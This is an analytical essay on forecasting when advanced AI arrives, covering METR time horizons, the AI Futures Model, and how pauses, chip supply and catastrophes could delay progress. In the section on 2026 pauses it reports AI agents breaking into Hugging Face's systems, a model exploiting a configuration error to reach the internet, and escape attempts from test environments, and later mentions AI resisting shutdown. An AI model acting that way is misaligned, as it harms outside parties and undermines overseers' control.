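In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the project's coding milestone, moved five years later, to 2034, when he assumed an exponential trend. With the faster doubling time of about four months, even an exponential trend gave 2030. He also noted faults in METR's data. The longer tasks tended to have more skilled human testers, and METR's way of fitting its curve can sometimes give an AI a shorter horizon when it does better on some tasks.

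Forecasters have extrapolated other quantities to a threshold, with similar problems. AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and was growing about fourfold each year. A naive extrapolation of that trend reaches $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Earlier forecasters asked when computers would match the human brain. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that they would do so by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed to train something like a brain, gave a median date of 2050.

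The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, expecting a trend to continue for about as long as it already has. METR's record begins in 2019, so this rule supports extrapolating it for several more years but not for thirty. The project still runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, though it admits that they become less trustworthy the further ahead they go.

### How the AI Futures Model works

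The AI Futures Model combines a trend, three stages and an allowance for work that people cannot speed up. It tracks a leading company's "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so doubling that efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The model converts effective compute into an ability to do research, which affects how fast the software improves.

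The first stage runs from the present to the Automated Coder. In the original version, a forecaster chose the METR horizon that such an AI would need, and the model calculated the effective compute this implied and simulated progress towards it. Growth in computing power and the number of researchers slows in later years, which delays the milestone, while help from AI brings it forward. Software improvements also become harder to find, so doubling the research effort does not double the rate of progress for long.

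The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of a company's AI research without human help. Besides coding, it needs what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste is when it masters coding, how quickly its taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company down.

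In the third stage, AI improves itself. Its milestones include an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project treats as AGI, and then superintelligence. The speed depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings got faster instead, which can lead to superintelligence within months.

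Nobody knows the right settings, so the project runs the model many times with values drawn from each forecaster's ranges, which produces a distribution of dates. In December 2025, the model's median for the Automated Coder with Lifland's settings was late 2030. His own adjusted forecast was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The distribution has a long late tail partly because, as the AI Futures Project explains, growth in computing power and labour slows over time. If the Automated Coder doesn't arrive in the early years of a run, it may therefore take decades.

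The project's previous model, with Lifland's median settings, had put a slightly stronger coding milestone in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031, and very little of the five-year change came from new facts about AI. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Part of that reduction corrected a programming error, and part corrected an assumption the modellers had not realised they were making, that software improvements do not get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, taking the need for experiments into account added another, and revised settings added the last.

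In 2026 new evidence moved the dates back the other way. The table gives each forecaster's median for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

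By August the forecasters had grown uneasy about relying on METR's horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also used a company's revenue and its "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up its software engineers, to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was then 2, that it would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrived, and that the uplift minus 1 would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

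Uplift is easier to interpret than a horizon of a month or a century, but its present value is very uncertain. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate uplift, reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and 4 moves it to September 2027.

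All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He had guessed the settings without first calculating the results, though the forecasters acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share assumptions about how fast computing power and software will improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

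Less than three months later, the model failed an important test of its forecasts of how soon AI would speed up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

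All of the update's authors now think that the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

To get new dates, the model's makers kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher was then February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May moved the median later, because the remaining simulations were accelerating less steeply. But these simulations were unlikely under the model, which has just made a wrong prediction that its makers cannot yet explain. Their simpler extrapolations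 mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The revision relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration from all causes were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 rather than treating it as a possibility. Small differences in the rate of acceleration produce large differences in the date, which is one reason for caution.

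### Measuring how far a forecast has slipped

A simpler way to update a forecast is to compare it with what has happened. *AI 2027* described events month by month and gave figures for things such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, so the AI Futures Project could estimate what fraction of the predicted progress had occurred. In its April update, it estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August it found a range of 70–90% and used 75%.

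An event that the scenario places 24 months after its start would take about 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace (24 ÷ 0.65) and 32 months at 75%. Kokotajlo calculated in August that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace.

Dividing by 0.75 assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about speed, so the method can't date an event that may never happen. The project thinks the assumption was roughly true of its account of coding, but found its section on mid-2026 less accurate. In that section, China's government had merged the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power, but there was little sign that either had happened.

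The method also needs a single pace, but the scenario's predictions came true at very different speeds. In an early grading, AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of the predicted level, while revenue was 80%. The combined figure depends on which measures the graders include and how they average them. In August the project dropped several older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the grade's rise from 65% to 75% does not necessarily mean that progress sped up.

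Finally, the calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario AI speeds up its own development. A company that reaches a useful research assistant late also starts accelerating late, so a small early delay can grow, though it can also shrink. Research speed-up was earlier one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, but by November, if METR's estimate was right, AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead. Dividing by 0.17 in the spring would therefore have given a badly wrong date.

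### How wide should the distribution be?

These revisions support "broad timelines", the view that a forecaster should spread her probability over many years instead of defending an early or a late date. The main argument for this view is that well-informed people still disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that any expert whose forecast falls outside it understands the question better than she does, and she has little evidence for that. The experts come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their arguments.

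The experts' forecasts also span a wider range of dates than their reputations suggest. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, forecast when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be ignoring nearly two-thirds of the probability.

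Some people who accept the wide distribution still argue that most researchers should concentrate on early arrival, because fewer people are prepared for it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world like the present one. They add that work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while long projects are often worthless if it comes early. Advocates of broad timelines agree that society should hedge against early arrival, but think that people already working on AI risk may neglect slower projects. A book that needs five years to have any influence keeps about 80% of its expected value if transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving first.

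Another objection is that broad timelines are wide partly because their milestones are vaguely defined. Advocates of broad timelines sometimes forecast AI that "could take over" if it were misaligned, or that makes half of all people permanently unemployable. People could argue for years about whether either had happened. A measurable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs, would reduce this problem, but its date might depend on a last few jobs that the law reserves for humans, which have little to do with whether AI has transformed the world.

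A wide range is also hard to use in conversation. "Between next year and the 2050s" may be honest, but to many people it sounds like no forecast at all. Giving the dates by which the probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75% is a reasonable compromise and safer than naming one year. *AI 2027* presented its scenario as an illustration, but many people took it as a prediction of that year, and they may dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes uneventfully.

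The argument from disagreement is also incomplete, because it supports a wide distribution only while the experts still disagree and their reasons are reasonably independent. Two forecasters who both rely on METR's horizon can both be wrong for the same reason, so combining their views might still give too narrow a range. And if some experts expect AGI around 2029 while others expect it around 2050, pooling their forecasts gives a distribution with two peaks and a dip between them, which is a poor reason to prepare mainly for 2040.

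Forecasters who share a model can still give ranges of very different widths. In August, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's distribution for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, just over three years. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, about 43 years. Both forecasts leave out war and regulation, so Lifland's range isn't wider because it allows for them.

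## Pauses, shortages and conflicts that postpone arrival

Models of research time leave out interruptions, so a forecaster estimating the actual arrival date has to judge how likely each interruption is and how long it would delay arrival. A two-year interruption may delay arrival by much less than two years, or by more if computing power grows slowly from then on.

### Three ways to model a delay

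Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate coding at the start of 2031 and AGI to arrive at the start of 2036. At the start of 2030, something interrupts research for two years.

The simplest model is a fixed shift, in which all research stops and later resumes exactly where it left off, so both dates come two years later. This model suits an interruption during which nothing useful accumulates, such as one that closes both laboratories and chip factories.

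Research may instead continue at a lower rate. If it runs at a fraction *r* of its normal speed for *L* years, the field loses (1 − *r*) × *L* years of progress, so two years at half speed cause a delay of one year. The delay is shorter for a milestone that the field would otherwise have reached early in the slow period. A milestone three months away at normal speed takes six months at half speed, so it arrives three months late.

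In the third model, progress stops and then partly catches up. Large training runs cease, but factories keep making chips, and researchers keep having ideas and testing them in small experiments. When the large runs resume, progress is faster than normal for a while. If it is 1.5 times as fast for two years, the field makes three years' progress between the start of 2032 and the start of 2034, which recovers one of the two lost years.

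| Model of the interruption | Automated coding | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2031 | January 2036 |
| Fixed shift of two years | January 2033 | January 2038 |
| Half speed for two years | January 2032 | January 2037 |
| Two-year stop, then 1.5 times normal speed for two years | September 2032 | January 2037 |

The half-speed and catch-up scenarios give the same date for AGI but different dates for automated coding. With catch-up, automated coding arrives 20 months late and AGI 12 months late, so someone who measured the delay soon after research resumed would overestimate the delay to AGI.

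Catch-up also has limits. A stockpile of chips cannot shorten steps that must happen one after another, and chip factories will cut production if their customers stop paying.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents in July when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that day. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

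Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also built a system that automatically blocks apparent attempts by a model to escape its test environment (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it didn't announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have thought the pause was continuing.

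On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a longer delay. For its next flagship model, Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its security work by January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

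None of these was a complete stop. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to offset some of the delay but by no means all of it, as in the catch-up model. OpenAI also went back to smaller runs before restarting its largest one.

Some of OpenAI's new precautions will slow its work even after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (the running of trained models) adds roughly 20% to the computing power that inference needs. If a company had a fixed supply of chips and monitored everything they did, the chips would do about 17% less research, and the company would lose at most two months of work each year. OpenAI monitors only part of its computing, so it should lose less.

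OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, METR's time horizon grows by about a fifth of a doubling in that time. Even if OpenAI makes up none of the lost time, the pauses delay it by less than a month. By comparison, new technical evidence moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder by more than two years between December 2025 and August 2026.

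Almost all the dates come from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is decent evidence of a delay, though not of its exact length.

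Forecasters also need to distinguish pauses in training from delays in release. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. A similar four-month delay would postpone the arrival of AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition requires commercial availability, but it would not affect a milestone that a company can reach in private.

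### When a rival keeps going

A pause at one laboratory delays AI's arrival only if no other laboratory gets there in the meantime. If the leading laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for twelve months, the frontier (the most capable AI anywhere) does not advance for the first six months, while the rival catches up. The rival then moves ahead at its usual pace. When the leader resumes, it is six months behind the rival, and the frontier is six months behind where it would have been.

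If the leading laboratory pauses and its closest rival keeps its pace, the frontier is delayed by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. If the lead is six months, a two-week pause delays the frontier by two weeks, and a ten-year pause delays it by six months. A pause by a laboratory that would have stayed behind does not delay the frontier.

The rival may not keep its pace, however. It could speed up by hiring the leader's frustrated researchers or buying chips the leader no longer wants, or slow down if it had been copying the leader's methods. Nobody can measure a lead to within a few weeks either, since companies keep their best models private for months.

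The companies acted in 2026 as though leads of a few months mattered. In August OpenAI paused some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the pause could put the two on different release schedules. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

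Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

If the leading laboratory and every laboratory less than twelve months behind it jointly pause for twelve months, the frontier is delayed by the full year. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but that agreement might be hard to reach.

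### Slowing down on purpose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. Whether later arrival would be safer is a separate dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and asks for limits on its speed instead.

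If critical capabilities are two years away at the normal pace of progress, delaying them by one year requires slowing progress to two-thirds of that pace, and delaying them by two years requires slowing it to half. If they are only one year away, even a one-year delay requires slowing progress to half the normal pace.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first measure is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

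The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considers a case in which six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would give a total delay of 84 days. If each wait were 60 to 90 days instead, the total would be between 12 and 18 months, which looks close to what Amodei hopes to gain.

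But these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can still use the previous model while they wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did, each wait delays research by only a third of its length. The six short waits would then add up to a delay of about four weeks, and the six long ones to between four and six months. The delay would be longer if each generation sped up research more, and shorter if researchers could do much of their capabilities work under Anthropic's exemption for alignment, safety and security research.

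OpenAI has proposed a different kind of rule, under which a company could pass each of a series of capability thresholds only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. The delay at each threshold could range from nothing, if the safeguards were ready when the model was, to years, if nobody knew how to build them. Forecasters who included this rule would have to predict the progress of safety research as well as that of AI.

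No laboratory has yet worked under either rule, so the best evidence on how long official pauses last comes from other sciences. Biologists' voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975. From October 2014 to December 2017, the United States paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and coronaviruses more dangerous. These cases suggest that a government's pause can outlast a voluntary one by years, but two cases are too few for a reliable average, and neither field had companies spending billions of dollars in a race.

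A national law that binds only American companies delays the frontier by no more than their lead over foreign rivals, unless it also slows those rivals. Amodei's plan therefore ends with coordination between governments, which he expects to be the hardest part to verify.

### Slower growth in computing power

Slower growth in computing power can delay AI, even if growth never stops. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon.

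They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). They then assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, and that ideas may get harder to find. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same steady rate *g*, the growth rate of the horizon settles at

*γ* × (1 + *k*) × *g*

Here *γ* measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and *k* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of experimental compute. The estimated *γ* is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The exact values matter little for the main result, which is that halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the horizon as long as *γ* and *k* stay constant.

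To check whether *γ* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small models within each of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. Plotted on logarithmic scales, horizon against training compute formed nearly a straight line, with the same slope across families and benchmarks. That slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not regard the evidence as decisive.

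The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025. In those projections, growth continues at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend would suggest. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A lasting slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it starts. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until 2028 and every eight months from then on. A milestone three doublings beyond the 2028 level comes one year late, and one ten doublings beyond it comes more than three years late. By contrast, a temporary pause followed by catch-up delays the nearest milestones most.

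Whitfill and colleagues also tried two changes to their model. Including the work of human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing, made little difference. Halving the growth of computing power still reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. Letting *γ* fall as models get larger had a much larger effect, lengthening the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

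The model's dates are already too late, because it starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, and the recent doubling time is about four. At the recent rate, the one-month horizon could arrive in 2027, before a slowdown beginning in 2028 could delay it. The model also assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more chips. METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent acceleration is a reason to doubt that assumption, although one company's faster progress does not show that software can keep improving for long without experiments.

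How long a complete freeze in computing power would delay AI depends on whether software can keep improving without more compute, which is disputed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI has estimated that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At these rates, software supplies about 45% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If software kept improving at the same rate with no new chips, a five-year wait would become eleven years. If algorithmic progress depends on ever larger experiments, as it does in the model, it would slow too, and the wait would be longer still.

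### Taiwan, memory and power

A war over Taiwan is the most obvious threat to the chip supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI processors, and makes most of them in Taiwan. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas, so a blockade could stop the factories without damaging them.

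The length of the delay depends mostly on whether the factories survive. Earthquakes have disrupted them only briefly. After a major one in April 2024, TSMC had most of its equipment running again within days. If a three-month blockade left the factories intact, AI companies would keep using the chips they already had, and some of the missing orders would arrive later. The catch-up model would then give a delay of weeks to a few months. This estimate comes from reasoning alone, because nobody has blockaded a major chip producer.

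A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would probably delay AI development by years. TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona took more than four years to go from announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024, even with peace, ample money and help from the company's Taiwanese engineers. If the world's AI computing power stayed frozen for four years while software kept improving at its old rate, the field would still make about 45% of its normal progress and lose a little over two years. If software progress nearly stopped as well, the field would lose almost four years. Production in America and South Korea would reduce the loss, while the deaths of engineers or a wider war would increase it.

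The probability of such a war is much less certain than the time needed to build a factory. People often cite 2027, but the statements behind that date are poor forecasts. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan could manifest within six years. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told his army to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to do so. Neither man gave a probability, and an army can be ready for decades without attacking. A 2023 forecast of AGI by 2043 did estimate the probability of war as one of several possible derailments, but a forecaster today would need separate, more recent estimates for a blockade and an invasion.

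A forecaster should distinguish the length of a possible delay from the average delay. If she sees a 10% chance of a war that delays AGI by four years, the average delay is about five months, but the actual delay would be either zero or four years. A company deciding whether to build a factory outside Taiwan needs to know that a four-year delay is possible.

Memory chips have been in short supply since late 2025. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which, according to the manufacturer Micron, takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory. New memory factories take years to build. The shortage is well documented, but its effect on AI research is less clear because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and laptops. It will probably slow progress, causing a delay of months over several years, if it causes much delay at all.

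A large data centre may also wait years for a grid connection, but a rich company can avoid some of the wait. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large data centre in Memphis about four months after starting work on it, partly because it ran gas turbines on the site. This becomes harder to repeat as data centres get bigger. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power will slow because larger projects need longer lead times. That would be a lasting slowdown of the kind Whitfill and colleagues model, and over a decade it could delay AGI more than a short blockade would.

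A shortage of computing power also does not have to slow research. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026, when use of its Astra model strained its computing power. Turning customers away can protect a company's training runs for a while, but revenue from customers funds the next generation of chips.

### If investors stop paying

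A slump in investment would slow purchases of new chips but leave existing ones in place. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, three years of computing power growing at half its usual rate would delay milestones by about a year and a half. If growth never returned to its old rate, milestones that depended on that recovery would be delayed longer.

The crash of 2000 gives some idea of how long a slump can last. World semiconductor sales fell by about a third in 2001 and did not pass their 2000 peak until 2004. The crash also left a lot of unused fibre-optic cable, which later internet companies could use cheaply. An AI crash might also leave cheap data centres that allow some catch-up, although chips go out of date much faster than cable.

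Investment in AI showed little sign of a slump in late 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, which UA.News calls the largest such sale in history. That money would let the company keep training models for some time after investors lost interest. But a record share sale is weak evidence about the 2030s, since investors also put in the most money just before a crash.

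## The yearly risk of a disaster that would stop AI research

Most of the interruptions described so far would delay AI research by months or a few years, but a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could delay it by decades or end it. To include such disasters, a forecaster has to decide how severe a disaster must be to stop the research, estimate the probability of one in a given year, and convert that into a probability over the whole period of the forecast.

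### Severity and time

Rearranging the hazard-rate formula gives the constant yearly rate of a disaster that has probability *P* of happening within *T* years:

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*

A 6% chance over a century is about 0.06% a year, or 0.6% over ten years. It is easy to use the wrong period, *T*. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. That was about 77 years away, so their yearly rate was 0.08%, not the 0.06% that a full century would give.

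The choice of severity matters much more. Many disasters that leave most people alive could stop AI research, because advanced chips come from a few factories that rely on suppliers in many countries. In the same tournament, nuclear experts put the chance that nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, and the chance that they kill more than a tenth of humanity at 8%, about 15 times as high. For superforecasters the ratio was 54. An extinction estimate therefore probably understates the risk to AI research by a factor of ten or more.

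The rate of disasters that kill a tenth of humanity is the best available substitute for the rate of disasters that would stop AI research. The number of deaths is an imperfect measure of whether AI research would stop, but most forecasters have estimated it.

### What the 2022 tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts after each step. The institute rewarded long-range forecasts partly based on how well participants predicted one another's answers.

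The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers asked about catastrophic pandemics only in a separate survey because they worried about spreading dangerous information about pathogens. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) reproduces the answers. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

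| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.85% | 4% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 1.5% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts in each of the first four rows are specialists in that subject, while the last row covers experts of every kind.

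A forecast of AI's arrival has to leave out the AI row, and without it the two groups' estimates are much closer. If an AI catastrophe is independent of the others, the experts' estimates imply a 9% chance (1 − 0.80/0.88) of a catastrophe from any other cause, and the superforecasters' imply 7%. Adding up the separate causes instead gives 13% for experts and 6% for superforecasters. These figures are rough because medians from different panels don't combine exactly, but they imply a yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe of about 0.1% for superforecasters and between 0.1% and 0.2% for experts.

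Nobody in the tournament estimated the chance that civilisation collapses. If a collapse would kill at least a tenth of humanity but need not kill everyone, its probability should lie between the figures for extinction and catastrophe. With AI removed in the same way, the range by 2100 is 0.6% to 7% for superforecasters and 3% to 9% for experts.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six. That included one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, one in a thousand from nuclear war and one in ten thousand from natural pandemics. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, lists his estimates alongside the tournament's.

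Subtracting AI from Ord's total leaves one in fifteen, or about 0.07% a year. This is lower than the tournament's rates for catastrophes, but it covers only permanent disasters. A forecaster who wants to count disasters that delay AI as well as those that pre-empt it would need a higher rate. Ord's figures are also personal judgements.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in most categories it did not. On nuclear war, the Forecasting Research Institute found three main sources of disagreement.

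Forecasters disagreed about how often such events have happened. Nuclear weapons have never killed a tenth of humanity, so many forecasters started from a rate of zero. Others counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event in 77 years, which gives a starting rate of 1.3% a year for any hostile use. The rule of three, a method for events that have never happened, divides three by the number of years without one. This gives 3.9% a year, which is an upper limit on the rates that fit the record reasonably well rather than a best guess.

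Participants with higher forecasts also gave more weight to near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis. To turn near misses into a yearly rate, a forecaster has to decide which incidents count and how likely each was to lead to war. If she counts ten in eighty years and gives each a 2% chance of leading to war, she gets 0.25% a year. If she gives each a 10% chance, she gets 1.25%, and historians cannot settle which chance is right.

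The third disagreement was over nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause catastrophic cooling, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Nuclear winter affects estimates of extinction most, because bombs alone would leave many people alive in the Southern Hemisphere and on remote islands. This may be why the two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of seven on nuclear extinction but only by a factor of two on nuclear catastrophe.

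The participants disagreed more about AI. According to Hadshar, those who gave low forecasts doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, or that it could reach and kill people in remote places. Those who gave high forecasts argued that AI safety was progressing more slowly than AI, and that an AI might resist being shut down. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

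The first results give little reason to trust one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people who did well were about as worried about long-run risks as people who did badly. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

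This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low AI figures, but not necessarily their nuclear ones. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters on engineered pandemics. A forecaster with no strong view could reasonably run the calculation with both groups' rates.

### Nuclear war

In a larger nuclear study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5%, or about 0.24% a year, and the median superforecaster said 1%, or 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public said 10%.

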